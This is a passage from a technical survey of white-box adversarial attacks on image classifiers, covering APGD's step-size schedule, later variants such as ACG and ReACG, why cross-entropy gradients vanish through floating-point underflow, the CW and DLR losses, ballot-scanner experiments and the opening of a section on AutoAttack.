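$$w_j = \big\lceil N\,(\ell_1 + \dots + \ell_j) \big\rceil, \qquad \ell_i = \max(0.25 - 0.03\,i,\; 0.06)$$

where ℓ_i is the length of interval i as a share of the run and the outer brackets mean rounding up. For 100 iterations the intervals are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shrink because small steps tend to raise the loss more often but by less, so there is less to gain from a long wait.

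APGD makes 19 updates between iterations 22 and 41. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of them raised the loss, and since 75% of 19 is 14.25, that means 14 or fewer.

Here is an invented run with ε = 8/255, so the first step size is 16/255:

| Checkpoint | Updates since the last one | Updates that raised the loss | Needed to keep the step | New highest loss? | Step size used | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
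| 22 | 22 | 12 | 17 | yes | 16/255 | halve |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 15 | yes | 8/255 | keep |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 12 | no | 8/255 | halve |
| 70 | 13 | 9 | 10 | yes | 4/255 | halve |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 8 | no | 2/255 | keep |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 6 | yes | 2/255 | keep |
| 93 | 6 | 3 | 5 | yes | 2/255 | halve |

At iteration 57, the second condition applies: enough updates raised the loss, but none beat the previous best, and APGD had left the step size unchanged at iteration 41. The best loss also doesn't improve between iterations 70 and 80, but APGD keeps the step size because it halved it at iteration 70. The last six updates use a step size of 1/255.

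The table leaves out the checkpoint at iteration 99 because, in the published pseudocode, it comes after the final update and has no effect. At most seven halvings can take effect in a run of 100 iterations, so the smallest step size APGD can use is ε/64.

APGD spaces its checkpoints according to the planned number of iterations, so the first comes at iteration 6 in a run of 25 and at iteration 220 in a run of 1,000. Stopping the longer run after 100 iterations would give a much worse attack than a run planned for 100, because the search would still be taking steps of 2ε.

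### The step-size and budget experiment

Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on four adversarially trained networks. Two came from Mądry and colleagues and two from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and colleagues, and each pair had one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Each attack used the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images. PGD ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. APGD ran with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations.

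PGD used the same momentum as APGD in this test, so any advantage for APGD must come from changing the step size or returning to the best point. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

APGD reached a higher average loss than PGD on all four networks and at every budget. The networks' robust accuracy was also lower under APGD, with few exceptions. PGD's loss tended to level off below APGD's at every step size, so a better fixed step would not have matched APGD. With a larger budget, APGD's loss rose more slowly at first and ended higher, as expected from a longer exploration phase.

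The results were similar when Croce and Hein removed momentum from PGD. The main difference was on MNIST, where PGD without momentum reached a much lower loss.

This is good evidence that APGD is better at maximising cross-entropy on these networks. But four adversarially trained networks are a small sample, and a favourable one for APGD, because a better search helps most when the gradient is informative.

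### How much the schedule adds on other models

On strong defences, APGD's gain over PGD can be small. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* compares the two attacks, both using cross-entropy loss, on 29 leading models from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust classifiers. With 100 steps each, APGD reduced robust accuracy more than PGD on 26 models, tied on two and did worse on one. The average gain was about 0.18 percentage points, and the largest was 0.41. On most of the CIFAR models, changing the loss made a much bigger difference.

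A gain of 0.18 points is worth having when it requires nothing extra, but it is too small to change anyone's view of a defence. The stronger reason to use APGD is that it doesn't depend on the user finding a good step size. A researcher who tunes PGD carefully may get nearly the same result, but readers of a paper usually can't tell how careful the tuning was.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) independently compared 102 attack implementations. Each could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary steps. Attacks were scored by how close they came to the smallest successful changes that any attack found, with 100% meaning a match for the best result on every image. With the L∞ budget used here, APGD scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.6% for BIM, the forerunner of PGD. On ImageNet, BIM was slightly ahead, at 98.0% to 97.0%.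 No attack that came first in any category used a fixed step, but BIM still scored well with one.

Differences between software libraries were sometimes much larger. The version of APGD in the ART library scored only 77.5% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues found that it ran five random starts by default instead of one, which used up more of the allowed passes. On ImageNet, the original APGD code, which defaulted to the cross-entropy loss, scored 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library, which defaulted to the DLR loss, scored 97.0%. A paper that uses APGD still needs to report the loss, the number of iterations, the number of restarts and the implementation, even if there is no step size to tune.

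### Later changes to the search rule

The best-tested successor to APGD keeps its step-size rule and changes the direction of each step. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, call it Auto Conjugate Gradient, or ACG. Writing g for the gradient of the loss, ACG follows the sign of

$$s_t = g_t + \beta_t\, s_{t-1}, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{\langle g_t,\; g_t - g_{t-1}\rangle}{\langle s_{t-1},\; g_{t-1} - g_t\rangle}$$

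where the angle brackets multiply two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. This looks like MIM's running sum, but MIM gives the past a fixed weight, while ACG recalculates β at every step from how the gradient has changed. The weight can even be negative, in which case the previous direction counts against itself. If the gradient has not changed at all, the formula divides by zero, and ACG sets β to 0.

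Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG and APGD on 64 RobustBench models, with 100 iterations and five starting points. The loss was the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. ACG fooled more images than APGD on 63 of the models, but by less than 1 percentage point on 57 of them. On about three quarters of the models, a single ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs. The two attacks took about the same time per iteration.

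ACG seems to do better because it explores more. With this loss, an attack targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest score. On CIFAR-10, ACG changed target at least once on 42.47% of images, compared with 1.36% for APGD. On images where ACG succeeded and APGD failed, the two ended up targeting different classes 96.14% of the time. APGD also wasted much of its movement, because projection kept returning it to roughly where it had been.

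One experiment shows when this matters. On the network with the largest gap, APGD left 49.67% of test images misclassified and ACG 55.77%. Yamamura and colleagues then tried switching direction rules partway through the run:

| Direction while the step was 2ε | Direction afterwards | Images misclassified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | gradient (plain APGD) | 49.67 |
| gradient | conjugate gradient | 50.85 |
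| conjugate gradient | gradient | 55.77 |
| conjugate gradient | conjugate gradient (ACG) | 55.77 |

On this network, the whole gain came from the phase with the largest steps. That supports Croce and Hein's decision to explore first, but it also suggests that APGD's own exploration is rather limited. This network is an extreme case, though, since the next-largest gain on any model was 1.18 points.

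Adjusting the schedule makes less difference. In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) used an automatic search to replace the constants 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 with 0.43, 0.24 and 0.08. For 100 iterations, this moves the first checkpoint from 22 to 43. On five CIFAR-10 networks, the new constants changed robust accuracy by at most 0.21 points. The resulting attack, ReACG, also limits β when it becomes very large, since a large β makes the search repeat its previous direction.

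ReACG gave the lowest robust accuracy of the three attacks on 25 of 30 models with the logit-difference loss and on 28 with DLR. APGD was still strongest on a few models that combine two networks, but even on those, ReACG succeeded on some images where APGD had failed. The ranking can also depend on the number of iterations. On CIFAR models, ReACG was typically stronger than ACG with up to 200 iterations but weaker with 400 or more.

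A random starting point in the ball may produce almost the same logits as the original image, so several random starts can end up repeating the same search. Output Diversified Sampling, by Tashiro and colleagues, picks a random direction in logit space and looks for a starting image whose logits are shifted in that direction. Different starts are then more likely to lead to different wrong classes. The attack needs several runs to do this, whereas ACG gets some of the same variety from one.

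It is also unclear whether the step size needs to react to progress. The Probability Margin Attack, from the same work as the 29-model comparison, lowers its step from 2ε to nearly zero along a preset curve, then jumps back to 2ε and lowers it again, without checking whether the loss is rising. It left all 29 models with robust accuracy between 0.42 and 0.79 points lower than APGD did with the same main loss. The difference can't all be due to the schedule, because the attack uses only part of that loss in its first stage. Still, much of APGD's benefit may come simply from starting with large steps and ending with small ones.

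The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists further variations, including update rules borrowed from network training and a version of PGD that draws its step sizes at random. New search rules are not always compared with the strongest existing attacks. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests a family of methods that need no projection. In an L∞ ball, a Frank-Wolfe step moves part of the way towards the corner given by the sign of the gradient, which is nearly what APGD does while its step size is 2ε. The plain Frank-Wolfe method beat PGD on three types of model and two datasets, but the study did not include APGD. Its suggestions for future work include an adaptive step size.

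### What a better search leaves unsolved

All of these methods depend on the gradient of the loss, so none of them can make progress if it is zero throughout the ball. If the classifier's output jumps from one value to another, as in the defence by Xiao and colleagues, the gradient gives little information about the output beyond the next jump.

On some defences, PGD with a fixed step of 2ε beat APGD. Croce and Hein suspect that these defences made the loss surface unsuitable for ordinary gradient search, so large jumps worked better as a kind of informed random search. APGD's smaller steps are then a disadvantage, because they refine the search around a point where the loss is misleadingly high.

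A misleading loss can also make APGD fail after its search has found an adversarial example. The published algorithm returns the image with the highest loss, and with cross-entropy, the classifier may still label that image correctly, as in the ten-class example from Liu and colleagues. Checking the label after every update and saving any adversarial example prevents this failure, but it doesn't help when the loss steers the search away from every adversarial example in the ball.

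## Why cross-entropy attacks can fail, and the loss introduced with APGD

An attack that follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss cannot make progress if that gradient is zero. On some networks the gradient is zero because the logits are too large, which has nothing to do with robustness. Croce and Hein introduced the DLR loss alongside APGD to remove this dependence on the size of the logits. Across the models they tested, changing the loss lowered average robust accuracy much more than changing the search rule did.

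### How the gradient depends on the logits

Call the logits z₁ to z_K, one for each class, and let y be the correct class. The network turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, and the cross-entropy loss follows from it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this loss is p_i with respect to a wrong class's logit and p_y − 1 with respect to the correct one. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is

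$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla z_i = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla (z_i - z_y)$$

The second form holds because the probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_y is the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. Each term points towards closing the gap between one wrong class and the correct one, but it is weighted by that wrong class's probability. These weights sum to 1 − p_y, so the gradient is close to zero when the correct class has a probability near 1.

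If a network gives an image logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1, and the first class is correct, the probabilities are 86.5%, 11.7%, 1.6% and 0.2%. The three wrong classes' weights in the cross-entropy gradient therefore add up to 0.135. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change which logit is largest on any image, so the rescaled network gives the same labels and has exactly the same adversarial examples. But the runner-up is now 200 behind instead of 2, so its probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷ and the gradient almost disappears.

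### Tiny gradients and exact zeros

A tiny gradient doesn't harm PGD, because the sign of 10⁻³⁰ is still 1. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and PGD doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero.

Networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic. The smallest positive number that this format stores at full precision is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Below that it has denormal numbers, which lose digits as they shrink, down to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. With two classes, the gap between the logits determines what happens to the gradient:

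| Correct logit minus the other | Probability of the wrong class | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 × 10⁻³ | accurate |
| above 17.3 | below 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | p_y rounds to 1, so the term for the correct logit disappears |
| above 87.3 | below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | the remaining term loses digits |
| above 104.0 | below 7.0 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | zero |

At logit gaps between 17.3 and 104, the attack still raises the wrong logit but no longer lowers the correct one. In 16-bit arithmetic, which some researchers use for speed, the whole gradient is already zero at a gap of 17.3.

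These limits apply at the last layer. The backward pass then multiplies that layer's gradient by the derivatives of the earlier layers, and if those are small, the gradient can reach zero sooner.

Processing images in batches can also shrink the gradient, because the standard software averages the loss over a batch, which divides each image's gradient by the number of images. Redgrave and Crum (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness*, measured the effect on four undefended ImageNet networks, with batches of 1 to 128 images. PGD's success rate fell most on Inception v3, from 94.54% when it attacked images one at a time to 85.47% in batches of 128. Summing the losses instead of averaging them removed the effect without extra computation.

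That drop came from attacks with a Euclidean budget, which limits the overall length of the change. Such attacks divide the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. The effect was weaker for the L∞ attacks discussed here, as expected if taking signs protects against shrinking gradients. Redgrave and Crum attribute the whole effect to vanishing gradients, but rounding at the last layer can hardly account for 9 points. Dividing by 128 has the same effect as widening the logit gap by 4.9, so it would push only a narrow band of images over the limit of 104. The small constant that software often adds to prevent division by zero may also have shortened some of the Euclidean steps. Whatever the cause, summing the losses instead of averaging them is a sensible precaution.

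### The rescaling test

If large logits cause an attack to fail, dividing them by a constant should make it work again. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published as a defence in 2019. They divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then ran 100 iterations of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images at ε = 0.031.

With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, and PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy. Since this division cannot change any predicted label, the high robust accuracy at the original scale was an artifact of finite-precision arithmetic.

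Attacks that use the same gradient can all fail together, as happened on this network. Its accuracy on the full test set was 81.30% without an attack. Croce and Hein ran APGD-CE and six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, three of them with momentum, at step sizes from ε/10 to 2ε. All seven left robust accuracy at 78.94%, while APGD with a loss based on logit differences reduced it to about 40%.

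Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, got the same result while keeping cross-entropy. Before computing the loss, they divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. The new gap is 1 however large the logits were. On the Atzmon network, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 79.12% with ordinary cross-entropy and 40.15% with the rescaled version. Recalculating the best gap at every step lowered it only to 40.12%. The small improvement is unsurprising, because with two classes their criterion gives a best gap of about 1.28, which is close to 1.

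Yu and colleagues blame rounding errors for the weakness of cross-entropy in general. Their refined loss also beat ordinary cross-entropy on 14 other CIFAR-10 defences, by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Rounding is a doubtful explanation for these smaller gains, because with more than two classes, rescaling also changes how the gradient divides its weight among the wrong classes, and so changes its direction even in exact arithmetic.

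For example, an adversarially trained network might give logits of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, with the first class correct. These values are well within the limits of 32-bit arithmetic. Ordinary cross-entropy puts 44% of its weight on the runner-up and the rest on the two classes further behind. Dividing the logits by the gap of 0.1 between the top two raises the runner-up's share to 98%. This changes the objective, which probably explains much of the gain on networks whose gradients were already sound.

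### The Carlini–Wagner loss

The simplest way to avoid the softmax is to use the logits directly. The Carlini–Wagner loss, or CW loss, is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$\mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

The gradient of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss is ∇(z_i − z_y), where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_i is the largest other logit. This gradient has a weight of 1 however confident the network is. Carlini and Wagner originally wrote the loss for targeted attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, they compared several objectives and found that the choice could dramatically change an attack's strength.

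Their main test case, defensive distillation, also involved the scale of the logits. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then removes the division, which leaves the logits much larger. Distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks succeeded on every image.

The CW loss also corrects a fault that rescaling alone may not remove. It is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit, so every adversarial example has a higher loss than every correctly classified image. Finding its maximum would therefore find an adversarial example whenever the ball contains one. In the ten-class example from Liu and colleagues, cross-entropy ranked the two versions in the wrong order. We can calculate the CW loss of each version from the published figures, because a difference between logits is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.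 The loss is −0.40 for the correctly classified version and 0.50 for the misclassified one, which is the correct order.

The CW loss scales with the logits. This normally makes no difference to a sign step, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the gradient of this loss too. For example, multiplying all the logits by 10⁻⁵⁰ would turn them into zeros in 32-bit arithmetic, though the classifier would also stop working.

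### The DLR loss

The difference of logits ratio divides the CW loss by another difference between logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\mathrm{CW}}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}, \qquad \mathrm{CW} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Here π₁, π₂ and so on are the classes ordered from highest to lowest logit, so the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

The proof that shifting and rescaling have no effect takes one line. Replace every logit z by az + b, with a > 0. The order of the classes stays the same, b cancels in each difference, and a cancels in the ratio:

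$$\frac{(a \max_{i \neq y} z_i + b) - (a z_y + b)}{(a z_{\pi_1} + b) - (a z_{\pi_3} + b)} = \frac{a\,\mathrm{CW}}{a\,(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})} = \mathrm{DLR}$$

Shifting or rescaling the logits leaves this loss the same function of the image, so its gradient with respect to the image is also the same. Cross-entropy is unaffected by shifts, because a shift multiplies every e^z by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but rescaling changes the probabilities and therefore the loss.

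For a correctly classified image, the DLR loss lies between −1 and 0. It is −1 when the second- and third-largest logits are equal, and it rises to 0 as the second-largest logit approaches that of the correct class. Like the CW loss, it is positive only when the image is misclassified.

The targeted form aims at one chosen wrong class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

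The targeted loss needs a different denominator because the target may be the class with the third-largest logit. In that case, the old denominator would equal the numerator for as long as the correct class had the largest logit. The loss would then be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero, which is the problem DLR was meant to fix. Including the fourth-largest logit in the denominator prevents this.

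The untargeted form therefore needs at least three classes and the targeted form at least four, so neither works as written on a yes-or-no problem such as reading a ballot.

### The losses on a four-class example

The table shows the earlier image with its original logits of 5, 3, 1 and −1, with 7 added to every logit, and with the original logits multiplied by 10 and by 100. The first class is correct, and the second is the target in the targeted form.

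| Logits | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, −1 | 0.145 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 12, 10, 8, 6 | 0.145 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 50, 30, 10, −10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 500, 300, 100, −100 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

The original DLR value is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The targeted form uses the average of the third and fourth logits, which is 0, so its value is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = −0.4. In 32-bit arithmetic, the last cross-entropy value is 0.

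The losses also differ in direction, even at the original scale. These are their derivatives with respect to the four logits:

| Loss | First (correct) | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.135 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| CW | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.125 | 0.250 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Targeted DLR | −0.120 | 0.200 | −0.040 | −0.040 |

An attack that increases cross-entropy slightly raises the logit of every wrong class. Increasing the CW loss changes only the top two logits, while increasing the DLR loss also lowers the third. Croce and Hein consider this an advantage because it favours images on which a single wrong class is close to overtaking the correct one.

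The DLR loss can also send the search in the wrong direction for a while, because it can increase without bringing the network any closer to a mistake. For example, lowering the third logit from 1 to −1 raises the loss from −0.5 to −0.33, although the runner-up is still 2 below the correct class. Invariance to scale therefore doesn't guarantee that DLR will beat the other losses on a network whose logits are of ordinary size.

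### Search rule and loss on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the losses on all 43 of their deterministic models trained for L∞ robustness. For each of the three untargeted losses, they ran APGD, plain PGD and PGD with APGD's momentum. They ran both PGD variants at three fixed step sizes (ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε), and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts.

Among the six fixed-step versions, the one that most often gave the lowest robust accuracy was PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. This was true for all three losses. The table compares its average over the 43 models with APGD's:

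| Search | Cross-entropy (%) | CW (%) | DLR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Changing only the search rule from PGD to APGD (down a column) gains 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with CW and 1.94 with DLR. Changing only the loss from cross-entropy to DLR (across a row) gains 4.37 points with PGD and 5.47 with APGD. Making both changes gains 6.31 points, and the loss accounts for between 69% and 87% of that, depending on which change comes first.

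APGD was still the more dependable search. It beat the best of the six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, on 37 with CW and on 35 with DLR. This is a demanding test for APGD because the comparison uses whichever PGD step size worked best on each model.

Eight of the 43 models account for practically the entire 5.47-point difference between the averages. The most extreme is a network by Pang and colleagues, on which APGD left 85.58% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0.49% with DLR. The Atzmon network is another of the eight. On the remaining 35 models, the differences cancel out. Cross-entropy was the stronger loss on about half of all 43 models, including the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, on which APGD left 44.56% accuracy with cross-entropy and 46.03% with DLR.

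The case for DLR depends on the minority of models where attacks using cross-entropy overestimate robust accuracy by tens of points, and nobody knows in advance whether a new defence belongs to that minority. A researcher who tested only a few well-behaved models could easily conclude that the loss hardly matters, or that DLR is slightly worse. On MNIST, for example, Yu and colleagues found that DLR was weaker than cross-entropy on all five of their models.

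The choice between CW and DLR is closer. With PGD, their averages are almost the same. When Croce and Hein took the best search for each loss on each model, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On the Atzmon network, CW did better by about 4 points. Dividing by a second gap seems to protect DLR against the worst cases, but makes it slightly weaker on some other models. For models trained against Euclidean attacks, the choice of loss made only a marginal difference.

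Targeted APGD-DLR, run once for each of nine target classes, beat five restarts of the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The largest gain was on a defence by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. The four extra runs give the targeted version an advantage, but they are unlikely to explain a 12-point difference. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually better.

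AutoAttack uses the targeted form for this reason. On the deterministic models in the main evaluation, robust accuracy under the targeted form was always less than 12 points above that under the best single attack. For APGD-CE, the largest gap was 89 points.

AutoAttack also keeps APGD-CE, despite that figure of 89. On all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than untargeted DLR. One explanation is that a randomised classifier may return different labels for the same image, so an example that only just crosses the boundary often fails on the next run. Raising cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the label has changed, which makes the error more likely to recur.

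### The ballot experiments

Vanishing gradients can occur without unusual training. The networks discussed so far were all proposed as defences, but the ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues found vanishing gradients in ordinary classifiers too. To their knowledge, nobody had reported this before in models without a defence.

Mahmood and colleagues trained each model on two grey-scale datasets. Each image of a bubble was 40 by 50 pixels, and an optical scanner labelled it filled or blank. Gray-B contains 42,679 images of blank and filled bubbles. Gray-C adds 423,703 artificial marks, called swatches, that lie close to the scanner's boundary between a mark and a blank.

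The smallest of the six models was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters. SimpleCNN (three convolutional layers), VGG-16 and ResNet-20 were convolutional networks. CaiT and Twins were vision transformers with about 56 million parameters each. None of the six models was adversarially trained.

Mahmood and colleagues attacked each model on 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that it classified correctly, so accuracy before each attack was 100%. They ran APGD once with cross-entropy and once with DLR, at budgets from 4/255 to 255/255. Because DLR is undefined for two classes, they kept only its numerator, which is the CW loss.

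At 255/255 the attacker could simply replace a blank bubble with a filled one, so every model's robust accuracy should be 0%. These are the results at that budget:

| Model | Gray-B, cross-entropy (%) | Gray-B, logit difference (%) | Gray-C, cross-entropy (%) | Gray-C, logit difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SimpleCNN | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| VGG-16 | 0 | 0 | 45.3 | 0 |
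| ResNet-20 | 100 | 0 | 64.4 | 0 |
| CaiT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The logit difference worked on every model. Cross-entropy failed on all three convolutional networks, although on VGG-16 only after training on Gray-C.

Because this experiment has only two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the logit difference does, as on the two-pixel image, and the two gradients have the same signs. The two attacks would therefore produce identical images at every step if they started from the same point and the arithmetic were exact. Any large disagreement between them must come from rounding error or different starting points.

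The two attacks did agree where gradients were sound. Their results were identical on the SVM at every budget and never differed by more than 0.2 points on CaiT. On Twins trained on Gray-B, the largest difference was 2.1 points, at 16/255, where cross-entropy left 30.3% and the logit difference 28.2%. Twins trained on Gray-C showed a large gap at the smallest budget, with 24.3% against 1.1% at 4/255, but both attacks reached 0% from 8/255 upwards. Apart from that gap, the transformers give little sign of masking. This doesn't show that cross-entropy is a good loss for transformers in general, because the two losses ought to agree when there are only two classes.

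At small budgets, masking affected the conclusion for ResNet-20 on one dataset but not the other. At 8/255, a change that Mahmood and colleagues considered invisible on a screen, the Gray-C model had a robust accuracy of 30.4% under cross-entropy and 0% under the logit difference. On Gray-B, both attacks left accuracy at 100% at the same budget. The cross-entropy attack failed on Gray-B at every budget, so it matched the logit-difference attack at 8/255 only by luck.

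Raising the budget ε can reveal a failed attack even without a second loss. Every image allowed at one budget is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε. For VGG-16 trained on Gray-C, robust accuracy under APGD-CE was 0% at 64/255 but 45.3% at 255/255, so the search at the larger budget failed.

### Where the gradients were zero

Mahmood and colleagues checked for zero gradients directly by running 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 and recording whether the gradient's largest absolute value was exactly 0. On the SVM, this did not happen at the first step for any blank or filled bubble, but on ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, it happened on all 1,000.

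The problem is clearest with SimpleCNN. The first gradient was zero on all 500 filled bubbles for the model trained on Gray-B and on 498 for the model trained on Gray-C. It was nonzero on every blank bubble for both models. With an unlimited budget, APGD-CE left exactly half the images correctly classified. It probably fooled the model on every blank bubble and almost never changed a filled one.

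For ResNet-20, Mahmood and colleagues also ran the older attacks with cross-entropy:

| Budget | Dataset | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | MIM (%) | APGD-CE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Gray-B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 255/255 | Gray-B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4/255 | Gray-C | 72.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| 255/255 | Gray-C | 48.0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 64.4 |

On Gray-C, PGD and MIM left accuracy at 16.6% at every budget of 4/255 or more. In a separate test for zero gradients, the first gradient was zero on 179 of 1,000 images (17.9%). The two tests may have used different images, but the figures are close enough to suggest that the attacks failed on the remaining 16.6% because the search never started.

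APGD-CE did much worse than PGD at large budgets, even though it was meant to improve on PGD. This may be because APGD relies on the loss value, which PGD doesn't use. With two classes, software that computes cross-entropy in the usual way returns exactly 0 once the logit gap passes about 17, well before the gradient vanishes. APGD uses the loss to measure progress, so if every value is 0, it keeps halving its step size and returning to the image it started from. Its first steps of 2ε may also move the image into a region where the gradient is zero. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

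FGSM's success on Gray-B is harder to explain, because a zero gradient at the original image should have stopped it. It fooled ResNet-20 on every image at 255/255, and at smaller budgets its results almost matched those of APGD with the logit difference (92.4% against 92.1% at 32/255, and 50.0% for both at 64/255). The FGSM run must have had usable gradients, perhaps because it started from a random point or used a different batch size. These results don't show that one step is better than many.

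### Checking the account of underflow

To find out why some gradients were zero, Mahmood and colleagues worked through the last layer of ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking swatches, both labelled as marks. The first had logits of 49.218 and −48.582 and a gradient of zero, while the second had logits of 18.516 and −18.059 and a nonzero gradient.

For the first swatch, e^49.218 is about 2.4 × 10²¹ and e^−48.582 is about 8.0 × 10⁻²². In 32-bit arithmetic, their sum equals the first number, because the second is too small to change its last digit. The probability of the correct class is therefore exactly 1, and its entry in the gradient, p_y − 1, is exactly 0. This part of the published account is right.

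The other entry is the probability of the wrong class:

$$p_2 = \frac{e^{-48.582}}{e^{49.218} + e^{-48.582}} \approx e^{-97.8} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-43}$$

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the result of this division is nonzero, although Mahmood and colleagues say it underflows to zero. The result is below the smallest number stored at full precision, 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, but about 240 times the smallest denormal number, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so it would keep two or three significant digits. At a gap of 97.8, the gradient is therefore imprecise but nonzero, and a sign step could still use it.

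The second swatch shows that whether the gradient vanishes depends on the wrong class's entry. Its gap is 36.6, so the correct class's probability also rounds to exactly 1, making that class's entry zero. The gradient is still nonzero because the wrong class's entry is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, comfortably within range.

Something else must have turned 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ into zero. Some hardware and software replaces all denormal numbers with zero to save time, which could explain it. Averaging the loss over a batch of 500 images would also be enough, since 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³ divided by 500 rounds to zero. Multiplying by small weights in the backward pass would be enough too.

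The most likely cause is a number format that Mahmood and colleagues mention. On recent Nvidia hardware, PyTorch by default computes convolutions in TensorFloat-32, which keeps the range of a 32-bit number but only 10 of the 23 bits after the leading digit. Its smallest positive number is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴¹, more than 30 times this probability. During backpropagation, the gradient would become zero at the first convolution it reached, unless the layers between the loss and that convolution had enlarged it considerably.

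The correction matters to anyone who wants to repair cross-entropy by changing the arithmetic. Switching off TensorFloat-32 might restore the gradient on this swatch, which it could not have done if the division itself had underflowed. It would not restore the gradient on images with a logit gap above 104. Using the logit difference as the loss avoids the need for such a change, because its derivatives with respect to the two logits are −1 and 1 for both swatches.

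## Comparisons on convolutional networks

On most adversarially trained convolutional networks, adding three more attacks to the strongest one lowers robust accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a minority, a single well-known attack overestimates robust accuracy by tens of points, and only a different kind of attack corrects the estimate. Much of the evidence comes from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein ran in 2020 on about fifty published models, mostly convolutional networks.

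### The four parts of AutoAttack

| Part | What it searches for | What it uses | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | highest cross-entropy loss within ε | gradient of the loss | one run of 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | highest targeted DLR loss within ε | gradient of the loss | nine runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | smallest change that alters the label | gradients of the logits | nine runs of 100 iterations |
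| Square Attack | a wrong logit above the correct one, within ε | output scores only | up to 5,000 queries |

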